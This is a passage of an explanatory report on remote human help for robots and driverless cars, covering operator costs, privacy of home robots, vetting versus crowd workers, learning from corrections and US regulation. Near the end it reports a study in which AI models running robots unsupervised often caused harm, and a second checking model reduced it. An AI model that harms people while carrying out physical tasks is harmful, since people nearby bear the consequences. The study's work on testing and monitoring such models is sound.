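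A person could fetch that bottle in about ten seconds. The robot takes 67 seconds, partly because it walks slowly and has weaker hands, and it needs an operator the whole time. At the illustrative $30 an hour, the operator's time costs 56 cents.

1X's $499-a-month subscription will be hard to sustain if remote operators do most of the work, as chief executive Bernt Børnich expects at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. If 1X spent the whole fee on operators at $30 an hour and nothing on the robot, it could afford about 33 minutes a day per customer. At the pace of the bottle test, an operator would use that time to do housework that takes a person about five minutes by hand. Giving 10,000 robots half an hour of help a day each would take nearly 900 full-time operators, about three times as many as Waymo needs for 3,000 cars.

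Scheduling helps with part of this problem. Because owners book sessions in advance, 1X can spread them over the day instead of paying operators to wait for requests. This works for chores that can wait, such as laundry, but not when the robot gets stuck halfway through a job it started alone, with the refrigerator open or a glass in its hand.

1X said at the launch that it would not let NEO pick up anything hot, heavy or sharp, even with an operator in control. This avoids the problem of the hot pan and is sensible while the robot still falls over, but it also rules out most cooking.

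### What the operator sees

During a session, an operator sees through NEO's cameras and hears through its microphones, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. This is far more intrusive than remote help at Motional, whose operators can't see or hear inside the car. A home robot's cameras have to show the kitchen when it unloads a dishwasher and the owner's clothes when it folds laundry.

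1X promises several protections. Owners use an app to set the hours when operators may connect, and must approve each session. Lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control, and the owner can end the session at any time. Owners can also have people blurred in the operator's view and mark rooms as no-go zones.

These controls are useful, but each has gaps:

- **Approval** comes from the owner. A guest, a child or a cleaner may not know what the coloured lights mean and has not agreed to anything.
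- **No-go zones** restrict where the robot goes, which is not quite the same as what it sees. A robot in the hall can look through an open bedroom door unless the software also blanks out that part of the picture. Reports also differ on what the zones cover. The Robot Report says the robot will never enter them, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as places it may not enter under remote control.
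- **Blurring** depends on software that finds people in every frame. If it missed one frame in 1,000 in a video with 30 frames a second, an operator would see a clear image of a person about every 33 seconds. It also does not hide a voice, a letter on the table or the label on a medicine bottle.

Blurring can also conflict with safety. An operator moving a robot's arm needs to know where people are and what they are about to do. A blurred outline shows where a child is, but not that the child is looking at the glass in the robot's hand. The robot's own software therefore has to keep the robot at a distance from people, without relying on the operator to notice them.

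It is less clear what 1X records and how long it keeps the recordings. In published answers quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, the company says it uses data from real tasks to improve the robot but does not sell the data or build customer profiles. Owners can opt out of contributing data.

The formal documents are much less specific. The pre-order terms require customers to consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers information the company collects through its website and other interactions. It lists contact details, payments and cookies, but not video, sound or maps from a robot in the home. It sets no period for keeping data, and it allows disclosure to service providers and law enforcement. 1X may well publish a separate policy for the robot before it delivers any. Until then, customers can't tell from the policy they agreed to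 whether the company will keep recordings of remote sessions.

A lawyer told TechRadar that it is nearly impossible to undo the use of data once a company has trained a model on it, so opting out later would protect only later recordings. It would be better if 1X asked for permission before the first session and left sharing off unless the owner turned it on. Børnich has an incentive not to do this, since the company needs household data to improve NEO.

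Owners can refuse operators altogether, but if NEO needs a person for most chores, those who refuse will have a $20,000 robot that only opens doors, fetches a few things and answers questions. Refusing will become more practical as the robot learns to do more by itself.

Børnich also acknowledges the risk of a security breach, The Jerusalem Post reports. A breach of NEO could be worse than a breach of a home camera, because the intruder could unlock a door as well as watch. Encryption and requiring approval from the owner's phone make a breach less likely. The limits on force, the no-go zones and the blurring should run on the robot, so that neither a dishonest operator nor an intruder at an operator's desk can switch them off.

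## Should the helpers be vetted staff or an open pool of workers?

Remote helpers may see inside someone's kitchen or answer questions that set a car moving, so home robot owners and car companies have to trust them. A company that uses vetted staff chooses a small number of people carefully and monitors their work. An open pool admits almost anybody, so protection has to come from how the software distributes the work and checks it.

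### How car companies vet their operators

May Mobility screens applicants by searching criminal records in several states, driving records and the national sex-offender database, according to its letter to Senator Markey. Tesla's applicants must have had a US driving licence for at least three years and must pass the Department of Transportation's drug test. Waymo also tests for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which makes sense because helpers may have to say whether a distant traffic light is red.

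The checks continue after hiring. Waymo randomly tests 45 per cent of its operators for drugs and alcohol each quarter, so if each draw is independent, an operator has about a 91 per cent chance of being tested at least once a year. May Mobility asks operators before every shift whether they are rested and sober, and a manager then judges whether they are fit to work. Operators can lie in their answers, but a manager who sees them every day may notice problems that an occasional laboratory test would miss.

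Trainees work up to helping live vehicles in stages. May Mobility's trainees practise on simulations and pass an assessment, then help real vehicles on closed roads, and finally on public roads under supervision. Waymo's trainees practise on recordings of real events before taking their certification tests, and all its helpers retrain every six months.

Vetting also extends to the workplace. Waymo's operators need a badge to enter and can't bring personal electronic devices onto the operations floor. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing. These rules prevent distraction and make it hard for operators to photograph the screen.

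Every session leaves a record. Interiano writes that Aurora's system starts recording when an operator opens the tool and links the session to the operator's user identity. May Mobility records its operators' screens. When it finds a badly handled request, it turns the event into a training simulation and coaches the operator. It dismisses operators whose mistakes are serious or persistent. Waymo withdraws an operator's certificate immediately after a mistake, which could tempt operators to hide mistakes, though the logs make that difficult.

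None of the seven companies said in its letter how many applicants fail or how often reviewers find a wrong answer, so outsiders can see that the vetting is thorough but not how well it works.

### What strangers have done with robots

An open pool could supply extra people when a company's own staff can't keep up. Its members would live in many time zones, so somebody would be awake at any hour, and a robot could reach a person who speaks its customer's language. It might also cost less, because the company would pay for answers and perhaps a small standby fee, but not for long training or idle shifts.

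People have controlled robots over the internet since the 1990s, when web users tended a small garden through a robot arm in the Telegarden project. In *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces*, Lasecki, Murray and colleagues (2011) tested how reliable such control could be. Their system, Legion, let anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk drive a small wheeled webcam around obstacles to a tea kettle a few feet away. The robot drifted left when it was supposed to go straight. Workers earned 5 cents if the crowd succeeded, and up to 10 cents more for finishing quickly and agreeing with the others. The researchers tested five ways to combine the workers' key presses, with ten trials of each.

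| Who controls the robot | Successful trials | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 4 of 10 | 56 seconds |
| Everybody, with the robot obeying every key press | 8 of 10 | 206 seconds |
| A weighted vote every second | 8 of 10 | 232 seconds |
| One random worker, replaced after five seconds of silence | 10 of 10 | 166 seconds |
| The worker who has agreed most with the others so far | 10 of 10 | 102 seconds |

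Trials with one worker mostly failed because the worker left before finishing, and replacing anybody who fell silent made every trial succeed. Voting on each movement worked less well because the crowd seemed unable to keep to one strategy, and because the robot received at most one command a second. If some workers want to go left round an obstacle and others right, a series of close votes can drive a robot into it.

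Three local students needed only 46 seconds on average, and the crowd was not especially cheap. Three workers at up to 15 cents each cost as much as 45 cents per run, while an operator paid $30 an hour who drove as fast as the students would cost 39 cents.

The experiment did not test hostile workers, who could agree with the others until the software put them in charge and then steer into an obstacle. Lasecki and colleagues suggest that where errors have consequences, it may be necessary to accept slower control for the sake of reliability.

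Later projects moved on to robot arms. For *RoboTurk*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2018) hired remote contractors to control simulated arms by moving an iPhone through the air. The contractors produced over 2,200 successful attempts, or about 137 hours of work, in roughly 20 hours, so six or seven people must have been working at once. In a separate test, users in California completed tasks through a data centre in China, 6,500 miles away, but took 24 to 28 seconds longer on average than through one in Oregon.

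Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, then used three real robot arms. In one week, 54 remote users operated them for 111 hours to search a cluttered bin, stack cups and flatten laundry. The pool was only partly open, since each user had a five-minute tutorial and a supervised first hour before working alone. Users could also speak to people watching the robots, and the phone app checked that they were holding the phone correctly and moving slowly.

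For *COBALT* (2026), Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues recruited more than 50 inexperienced people in nine countries, who used their phones to complete over 6,700 tasks on simulated robot arms in five days. In a smaller study of 12 people, a short training course made newcomers faster and less likely to have to restart a task.

These projects collected examples for training robots, where mistakes matter much less than they do when helping a robot in trouble. Agarwal and colleagues could improve their data by keeping only attempts in which the arm took a fairly short path. In their smaller study, people using phones reset the task in 29 per cent of attempts. They could do so because the task ran in a simulator, whereas a helper can't undo a real robot's mistake if it has broken a glass.

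Some people may even help for free. *RoboCade* (Mirchandani, Tang and colleagues, 2025) turned the control of real robot arms into a game with points, badges and a leaderboard, and 18 users found it 24 per cent more enjoyable than a plain version. But players want interesting tasks at times that suit them, so they may not be available when a robot is stuck on a dull problem and needs help immediately.

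Strangers already drive robots on pavements. FrodoBots' *About EarthRover School* invites anyone with an account on the chat service Discord, a decent internet connection and a game pass to drive its robots around the world. According to FrodoBots' *What is an EarthRover?*, owners can also rent out a robot or give anybody control by sending a link. *5 AI Teams*, a robot competition's page, reports over 2,000 hours of recorded human driving in more than ten cities. This is good evidence that strangers will do the work, but the page gives no collision rate, so it doesn't show that they do it safely.

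Companies that sell help on demand are closer to the vetted-staff model. Aktoria, which rents out trained operators, promises to cost at least 50 per cent less than an in-house team, according to Y Combinator. Halving the $41 hourly operator cost from the cost section would save a company with 20 robots per operator about $1 per robot-hour. The gig-work platform Instawork advertises 8 million workers and a skilled workforce "within hours, not weeks" in *The human advantage in the robotics revolution*. A wait of hours is short for on-site repairs but far too long for a car stopped in an intersection. Instawork is also developing virtual-reality training for remote control, mainly to help laboratories collect more data.

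### How each model guards against harm

The two models need different protections against the same harms.

| Harm | Protection with vetted staff | Protection in an open pool |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | Long training and a certificate for each task | Several people answer the same question |
| Carelessness | Supervisors, breaks and reviews | Test questions, and no more work for people who fail them |
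| Malice | Criminal checks and a supervised room | Random assignment and limits on what one person can do |
| Stolen or rented accounts | Badges and company computers | Repeated identity checks |
| Spying | No phones in the room | Pictures that show as little as possible |
| Unclear liability | The employer usually answers for its staff | One company agrees in advance to pay for damage |

Liability is the easiest of these to overlook. If an EarthRover's owner shares a link that lets someone else drive the robot, and it knocks somebody over, the driver may be an anonymous person in another country. The owner, the driver and FrodoBots could each argue that one of the others should pay.

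### Can a vote replace training?

Suppose each worker in an open pool answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 5 per cent of the time, and the workers' mistakes are independent. A majority of three is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

By this calculation, a vote among three strangers is more accurate than one trained operator who is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The software asks the third stranger only when the first two disagree, so it uses about 2.1 answers per question on average. The vote is cheaper if a stranger's answer costs less than about half as much as the operator's.

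But people who look at the same picture tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that glare or a bad camera angle misleads every worker on 2 per cent of questions, and that independent mistakes on the other questions bring each worker's total error rate to 5 per cent.

| | One worker | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mistakes are independent | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Everybody misreads 2% of the pictures | 5% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
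| Everybody always makes the same mistakes | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the middle row, the vote is worse than the trained operator, and adding voters cannot bring the error rate below 2 per cent. Training may help more with such pictures, because an operator who has seen glare hide a red light can learn to look again or to say that the picture is unclear.

Paying workers to agree encourages them to copy each other. Legion based workers' bonuses partly on agreement with the crowd, and when the researchers showed workers which key the crowd had chosen, the workers quickly learned to copy it. A company should therefore hide other workers' answers and base pay on test questions whose answers it already knows.

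When a wrong "go" is much worse than a wrong "stop", the software could require all three workers to approve a movement. If their mistakes were independent, they would all approve an unsafe movement once in 8,000 times, but about one safe movement in seven would not get approval.

### Malicious workers

If one person in a pool of 1,000 helpers is malicious and sessions are shared evenly, that person handles about 1,000 of every million sessions. By the rough estimate in an earlier section, Waymo's operators may answer about a million requests a week, so a fleet of that size using such a pool could have about 1,000 sessions with the malicious helper every week.

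Voting gives only limited protection against malice. If three workers answer each of a million questions, the malicious worker takes part in about 3,000 of the votes and wins a vote if either of the other two makes an honest mistake. At a 5 per cent error rate, that happens in nearly 300 of those votes.

Reviews work well against a helper who misbehaves constantly. If reviewers check one session in ten at random, they catch that helper after about ten sessions on average. A patient attacker is more dangerous, because they can behave perfectly for months and wait for one valuable session, such as one with a home robot that can unlock the front door.

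Vetted staff can be malicious too, but a vetted team is smaller than an open pool. If one operator in 1,000 were malicious, a company with 300 operators would have about a 26 per cent chance of employing at least one. An open pool of 10,000 would probably contain about ten. If screening reduced the rate to one in 10,000, the company's chance would fall to about 3 per cent. These rates are illustrations, since nobody has published real ones.

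The calculations also assume that software assigns the sessions. On many gig platforms, workers choose their own jobs, and someone who wants to look inside homes would choose jobs in homes. Tesla's operators can't connect to a car of their choice, and an open pool should have the same rule.

### Spying, false identities and intruders

An operator can spy through the robot's camera without giving any wrong answers, so neither comparing answers by vote nor reviewing the robot's movements would reveal it. Taking pictures away is hard in a supervised room without phones, but the company can't stop a gig worker at home from filming the screen. It can only limit what the worker sees, for example by sending one cropped picture with no address instead of live video.

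Another weakness of open pools is that an approved worker may let someone else use their account and control the robot. In Britain, food-delivery apps tightened their identity checks after the government complained that riders were renting their accounts to people who had no right to work there.

Vetting can fail in a similar way, because a criminal-record check only covers the name a worker gives. In 2025 a US court imprisoned an Arizona woman who had helped North Korean workers use stolen American identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. A worker with a stolen identity could easily pass a background check, since the clean record belongs to somebody else. This is perhaps the best argument for making operators work in a guarded building, where a colleague can compare their faces with their badges.

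An attacker may not need to be a worker. In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington interfered with the connection to their own remotely operated surgical robot. They could delay, drop and change the operator's commands, and make the robot stop repeatedly by triggering its safety system. Encryption and checks on who is sending commands would prevent most such attacks. Repeated stops are worrying for driverless cars because an attacker could use them to block a city's streets without steering any car.

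Hollister (2026), in *The DJI Romo Robovac Had Security so Poor*, reports that one man remotely accessed thousands of DJI's robot vacuum cleaners. A flaw in a shared system can expose far more robots than one malicious worker would be assigned.

Car companies have several defences against intruders. Tesla and Waymo require a hardware-based login, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Waymo's operators use only company computers and cannot access the systems that decide which tools each person may use. Zoox's cars communicate over a private wireless network. An open pool would probably have to let people use their own phones and laptops, some of which would carry malicious software.

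### The dispute over Waymo's staff in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's operators are in the Philippines. They are vetted staff too, so the dispute is about how far a company can rely on vetting people in another country.

Senator Markey's office calls the arrangement an unnecessary risk that none of the other six companies takes. The overseas operators need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, so no American authority has tested whether they know the rules of the road. The office also argues that foreign laws may apply instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection, and that the longer signal delay adds to the danger.

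Republicans have objected too. Representative Buddy Carter asked the US Transportation Department to investigate, citing road safety and national security, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In Canada, *Tell Doug Ford* (Khasir, 2026), a petition against Waymo's expansion into Ontario, objects that local jobs could go to support staff in low-wage countries. Better vetting would not address that concern, which is about work and pay.

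Waymo replies that it continuously verifies the Philippine licences and requires clean driving records, drug tests and upper-intermediate English. It also trains these operators in local American road rules and directly supervises the contractors that employ them. It cites its American emergency team and the onboard veto as further safeguards.

The argument about licences seems weaker than it first appears. A driving test doesn't measure how well somebody can interpret a video picture in a few seconds, and an operator with a Michigan licence hasn't taken a Texas test. Motional also makes an exception for a few operators who can't get a licence because of a physical disability. Markey's office says this is very different from Waymo's policy, but the exception suggests that a person can judge a street scene without a licence. Waymo's test for each type of request is closer to the job, but Waymo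 sets and marks the test itself and doesn't publish the results.

The security argument is harder to dismiss. Waymo's overseas operators can't steer a car, but they can give it wrong answers and see pictures of American streets. A criminal or foreign government could bribe an operator abroad or in Arizona, but American police could investigate the Arizona case more easily. An American company may also find it harder to check records abroad, and a clean driving record means less in places where the police record fewer offences.

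The best-known mistake, the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, came from an operator in Michigan. Markey's office asks whether that operator had a US licence, and given the location, the operator probably did. Moving every job to the United States would not have prevented the mistake, because the operator was already there.

One mistake by an American operator doesn't show that the overseas staff are equally good, though. Even if the overseas staff were twice as likely to make such a mistake, and both groups answered the same number of these questions, there would be a one in three chance that a single known mistake came from the American group. Waymo could settle much of the dispute by publishing its operators' error rate for each country.

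### Dividing the work

A company could also use both kinds of worker. An open pool would answer harmless questions, vetted staff would handle anything that moves the robot, and dangerous actions would need two people.

The company should sort questions by the worst thing the robot could do after a wrong answer, because questions that look easy can still be dangerous. Asking whether a school bus has its signals on looks like the picture-labelling that crowd workers do every day, but the answer set a car moving. A wrong answer to the earlier question of which bowl to put in the microwave could start a fire, because one of the bowls was metal. The company could safely ask strangers whether a taxi seat is dirty or where one parcel ends and the next begins, because a mistake would lead only to an unnecessary clean or a second attempt at a grasp.

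This would reduce the work of the vetted staff. In the earlier example, with 10 one-minute requests arriving each minute, 15 operators kept the average wait to about a second. If strangers took 60 per cent of the requests, seven vetted operators could answer the rest with an average wait of under three seconds.

An open pool would help much less in an emergency like the San Francisco blackout, when cars sent requests to check whether they could cross junctions whose traffic lights were out. Strangers could not answer those requests, because the answers control whether a car moves. A better reserve would be people the company has already vetted, such as depot workers and former operators, each certified for one or two types of request. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators for remote help.

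If 100 reservists each spent two paid days a year renewing their certificates at $30 an hour, that would cost $48,000 a year, compared with about $263,000 a year to staff one desk round the clock. The company would also have to pay them to be on call. They would need a secure place to work, since answering from home would remove the protection of the supervised room.

The two-person rule suits rare actions that could do serious harm, such as unlocking a front door or overriding a limit on force. If one operator in 1,000 is malicious and the software picks two at random, both will be malicious about once in a million actions. Somebody with one stolen account could not act alone either. The two operators should work at different sites, so they can't easily collude, and neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

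One person should be able to stop a robot alone, because a second approval could come too late. But a malicious operator could then stop cars in busy intersections. The software could limit this by requiring a supervisor to confirm further stops once an account has stopped a few robots within an hour.

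## Do robots need less help as they learn from it?

Each rescue leaves a log of the sensor readings from when the robot got stuck, the operator's correction, and what happened afterwards. Engineers can train the robot's software on these logs, and because all the robots in a fleet usually run the same software, one rescue can improve every robot. In its letter to Senator Markey, Motional describes using human-reviewed path plans as "high-confidence training data" so that its cars ask for help less often.

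In laboratories, robots that learn from human help come to need less of it on the same task, sometimes within hours. Companies also report progress, but their figures rarely show how much of it came from operators' corrections.

### Learning from corrections

The simplest way to train a robot is to record people doing a task and have the software copy them. But skilled people make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. A small mistake can take the robot into a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it makes another mistake. Suppose a task takes 100 movements and the robot has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each. On average, one movement goes wrong if the robot always recovers at once, compared with about 37 if it never recovers.

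In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. A person demonstrates the task, and the software trains on the recordings.
2. The robot tries the task and gets into situations that its own mistakes create.
3. A person supplies the right movement for those situations.
4. The software adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains again on the whole collection.
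5. The robot tries again, and the cycle repeats.

In the original DAgger method, a person supplies the right movement for every situation the robot visited, which is awkward for steering or grasping. In a later version, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it does badly, and the takeover is recorded as a correction. Remote help is similar, but the robot usually decides when to call, so it gets no corrections for failures it doesn't detect.

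When help also serves as teaching, the robot in the most trouble is not always the best one to help. Fleet-DAgger, the 2022 system that ranked 100 simulated robots for help, normally put stuck robots first. But robots that are just starting to learn get stuck so often that operators would spend all their time resetting them. For an initial period, Fleet-DAgger therefore left stuck robots idle and had operators steer the ones still running. It used each robot's uncertainty as a rough guide to the value of a lesson, rather than calculating that value. A company with customers waiting could hardly leave stuck robots idle, so this rule suits training before launch.

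Hoque and colleagues measured success by the *return on human effort*:

(people ÷ robots) × successful tasks ÷ (1 + human time spent)

If 10 people spend 400 units of time helping 100 robots, which complete 5,000 tasks, the return is (10 ÷ 100) × 5,000 ÷ (400 + 1), or about 1.25. In the simulations the return rose over time, so completed tasks were growing proportionally faster than human time. Another fleet received the same amount of human time as extra demonstrations before it started, and after that people only reset its robots. It completed fewer tasks, which suggests that corrections at the right moment help more than the same amount of time spent on demonstrations.

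The helpers in the simulations were programs that had already mastered the tasks. When two real people helped four robot arms push a cube around over the internet, Fleet-DAgger beat the alternatives only slightly. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good movements, which makes the robot's software look uncertain even though either choice would work.

### Practice as well as copying

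A robot that only copies corrections will struggle to become better than the people who correct it. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries things for itself and learns from whether they worked. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines human corrections with reinforcement learning in a system called HIL-SERL.

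For most tasks, a person first steered the arm through 20 to 30 demonstrations and trained a program to recognise success from camera images. The arm then practised while the person watched and took over when it got stuck. The system kept the demonstrations in one collection and the arm's own attempts in another, and drew half of its training examples from each. It stored every correction in both, so corrections counted for more in training than the arm's other movements. The person stepped in often at first and less as the arm improved. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that carry the arm all the way to success, because the software then overestimates how well the arm was doing before the person took over.

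The table compares the result with a robot that learned only by imitation from a similar amount of human data.

| Task | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 95% | 100% | 1.25 hours |
| Passing an object between two arms | 79% | 100% | 2.5 hours |
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 1.5 hours |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 6 hours |
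| Average of all tasks | 49.7% | 100% | |

HIL-SERL was also 1.8 times as fast on average. These figures compare two methods, not the same robot before and after corrections, and the robot's own practice explains part of the difference. In one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts, with no live corrections. It succeeded 100 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for imitation. Each robot also learned a single task at a fixed workstation, which is much easier than working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

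Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, applied a similar idea to longer jobs in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It trained a second network to estimate how long the robot still needed to finish. If the estimate drops from 40 seconds to 30 over five seconds, the movements in between saved five seconds. The software labels movements that save enough time "positive" and the rest "negative", and the robot's model trains on both. When the robot works, it receives the "positive" label as part of its instructions, so it favours movements that save time.

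Operators' corrections always get the "positive" label. Amin and colleagues do not rely on corrections alone because taking over disrupts the attempt, and because corrections vary in quality and cannot teach subtle things such as speed. Corrections mainly help with large mistakes.

The training more than doubled successes per hour on two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut the failure rate by more than half. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

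An operator would save less time than these results suggest. Suppose a robot's success rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent while its successes per hour double from 10 to 20. Its failures fall only from 2.5 to 2.2 an hour, because it makes many more attempts. The operator is nearly as busy as before, but the company gets twice as much work done.

Several projects in 2026 took these methods out of the laboratory or tried to learn more from each correction. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Physical Intelligence's method to a humanoid shop robot. *ReF-HIL* (2026) trains an arm on five real tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations each, and is designed to learn from both the human correction and the region around it. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses brief human takeovers of pavement robots as evidence of what people prefer, since each takeover shows both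 a good movement and one that the person rejected. The retrained robot drove more cautiously and needed fewer interventions than the version trained only by imitation.

### What companies report

According to Rojas, the navigation model that Serve Robotics announced in December 2026 replaces hand-written rules with a single learned system that uses cameras and laser sensors. The model cut interventions by a third, which is good evidence that better software reduces the need for help, but it does not show that the software improved by learning from operators.

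The size of the gain is also unclear because, as BTW Media points out, Serve has not published how often its delivery robots need assistance. A third fewer interventions could mean two per kilometre instead of three, or one every 100 kilometres instead of one every 67. It also matters whether Serve counts interventions by distance or by time, because its robots became faster. If interventions fell by a third per kilometre, a robot going 50 per cent faster would need as many per hour as before.

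Baemin's robots in Seoul improved more, with interventions per delivery falling to about an eighth in under two years, equivalent to halving about every seven months.

Coco Robotics has had much more human driving to learn from than its rival Serve, because remote pilots steered Coco's robots with Xbox controllers, as Sherwood News reported. Coco says it is developing ways for its models to learn from every intervention, but gives no figures for the effect.

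In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 the share was about 6 per cent, which Motional attributes to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. These shares describe the mix of requests, so we can't tell from them whether the number of requests fell. The table shows two possible histories that fit these shares, both starting from 100 requests over a fixed distance in 2022.

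| Requests over the same distance | 2022 | 2026, if other requests stayed the same | 2026, if the total stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoving obstacles | 90 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Everything else | 10 | 10 | 94 |
| Total | 100 | 10.6 | 100 |

In the middle column, the cars need about a tenth as much help as before. In the last column, they need just as much help as before, and other kinds of problems are nine times as common, perhaps because the cars now drive in harder places. The true figures could fall between these columns or outside them. It seems very likely that Motional's cars got much better at passing obstacles, since total requests would have to have grown fifteenfold for obstacle requests not to fall. Motional could show how much the total changed by publishing requests per mile for both years.

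### Why the need for help may not disappear

Robots face new problems in new places. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA*, reported that the routing Serve had tuned in Los Angeles did not carry over to Miami Beach. Serve's head of safety, Streeter (2026), writes in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that the company has to calibrate its robots for each city's conditions. Indoor robots face a similar problem when the lighting or background changes, and *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises recent methods of learning from corrections for not dealing with such changes explicitly.

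Expansion can therefore hide learning. Suppose a company's robots needed help 4 times per 100 kilometres in their first city and now need it twice. If the company opens in a second city where they need help 6 times per 100 kilometres, and they drive equally far in both, the average is back at 4. Conversely, a company that stays on the same few routes can report a steep fall that would not hold in a new place. Figures for each city, by months since launch, would show both effects.

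The requests that remain also tend to be harder. Suppose 90 of every 100 requests take an operator 20 seconds and the other 10 take two minutes, a total of 50 minutes of work. If the robots learn to handle 80 of the easy ones, the number of requests falls by 80 per cent but the work by only 53 per cent, to about 23 minutes. The average request now takes 70 seconds instead of 30. A company that cut its operators in proportion to the number of requests would have far too few.

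Robots can learn from bad help as well as good. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that labelling every correction "positive" makes sense only if the experts' corrections are always good. After an operator's wrong "No" about the school bus in Austin, the car drove on and nobody was hurt, so a program that judged answers by whether the trip continued safely would count that one as a success. If the company trained on it, the whole fleet could learn to repeat the mistake. Having a person review corrections before training, as Motional seems to do, is therefore a safety measure, particularly if the help comes from an open pool that might include malicious workers.

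### Operators who lose practice

Better robots also leave operators with less practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated factories. Machines take over the routine work that keeps people's skills fresh, but people still have to step in when something unusual happens.

Large fleets can hide the problem, because a company can keep its operators busy by giving each of them more robots. But each operator will still rarely handle some kinds of emergency. If one kind happens once a week across a fleet and 300 operators share the requests, each of them will see it about once every six years. Sending all such cases to a team of 30 would give each member one about every seven months, although a smaller team means longer waits when several emergencies happen at once. Some tools, such as Waymo's 2-mph tool for stranded cars, may never be used live.

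The car companies keep training their operators after they qualify, and Motional's sessions cover new kinds of situation as they arise. None of the companies has published evidence on how fast operators' skills fade or how much training prevents it. A company could measure how well skills last by inserting recorded emergencies into quiet shifts, as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. These drills would keep operators in practice and show how many still respond correctly.

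### Could an AI model answer first?

A large AI model in a data centre might answer many requests before they reach a person. It could run on far more powerful hardware than a robot can carry and answer thousands of requests at once. That would have helped during the San Francisco blackout, when operators fell behind on simple questions.

No robot company seems to have published results from a system in which a larger model answers robots' live requests for help before a person does. The closest example is a delivery-robot company's article in The Robot Report, which describes a cloud-based vision-language model that looks for emergency scenes, crime scenes and unmapped roadworks, where wet cement can look just like ordinary pavement. The model warns the robot but does not steer it, because delays and lost connections would disrupt a robot that depended on the cloud for steering. Warnings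 are a sensible place to start, because a false one probably causes only a detour.

In AURA, a system for city robots (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), a person gives high-level instructions and an AI model controls the movements. The person is still involved each time, but no longer has to steer continuously, which is the tiring part.

*LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 92 simulated and 13 physical robot tasks, and found that they generally had high rates of harm when running robots unsupervised. The tests included requests that a robot should refuse and hazards that appeared partway through a job. Adding a separate AI model to check the task, each action and each irreversible step reduced harm for all six, and the robots still completed most of the tasks they had completed without it. The tested models were planning whole jobs, so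 they might do better on a narrow question such as which lane a set of cones closes. The result still suggests that a second model is more useful for checking a robot's actions than for giving it permission to act.

An AI operator could also repeat the same mistake across many cars. If 1,000 cars ask about dark traffic lights and human operators are wrong 2 per cent of the time, about 20 cars get a wrong answer. A model that misjudges that kind of junction could give all 1,000 the same wrong answer within minutes. The AI operator would also need to recognise which questions to pass on to a person, and the small models that Pathak and Krishna tested were very bad at judging their own confidence. If it handled the easy requests, human operators would get even less practice.

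A company could limit these risks by letting the model answer harmless questions and keep a robot where it is, while a person still approves anything that sets a car moving. This would not clear a queue like the one in San Francisco, where the cars were waiting for permission to go. Before letting the model give that permission, the company would have to compare the model's answers with its operators' answers on many thousands of past requests, including the rare ones where wrongly letting a car go could kill somebody.

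## What do laws and standards require?

No federal rule in the United States governs who may help a driverless car from a distance, where that person may sit or how quickly the signal must arrive. California regulates some of these matters. Germany, Britain, Japan and China have their own rules, which differ most on how closely a remote person must watch the car. For other robots, the law mostly covers the machine and its owner, and seldom the remote worker.

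### Unfinished business in Washington

No federal standard covers latency or remote operators' qualifications and location, and the companies investigated set their own limits, according to a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Markey began the investigation on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions to each of seven companies, none of which would disclose how often operators step in. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Markey that some of the company's operators work overseas.

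When the report came out on 31 March, Markey wrote to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asking it to open an investigation. In the letter, Markey (2026) concedes that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. The same day, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a bill with standards for operators' location, latency and qualifications, and for reporting. By early December 2026, neither seems to have led to a federal rule. A latency limit would be the hardest of the promised standards to write, because nobody has shown what delay makes advice dangerous.

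An earlier Markey bill, the AV Safety Data Act of January 2026, would make NHTSA collect driverless cars' mileage, unplanned stops and injuries, according to Markey's office (2026). Those data would not show how often the cars need remote human help. Representative Kevin Mullin, who had introduced the same bill in the House, introduced another in July 2026 to stop driverless cars from impeding emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026)).

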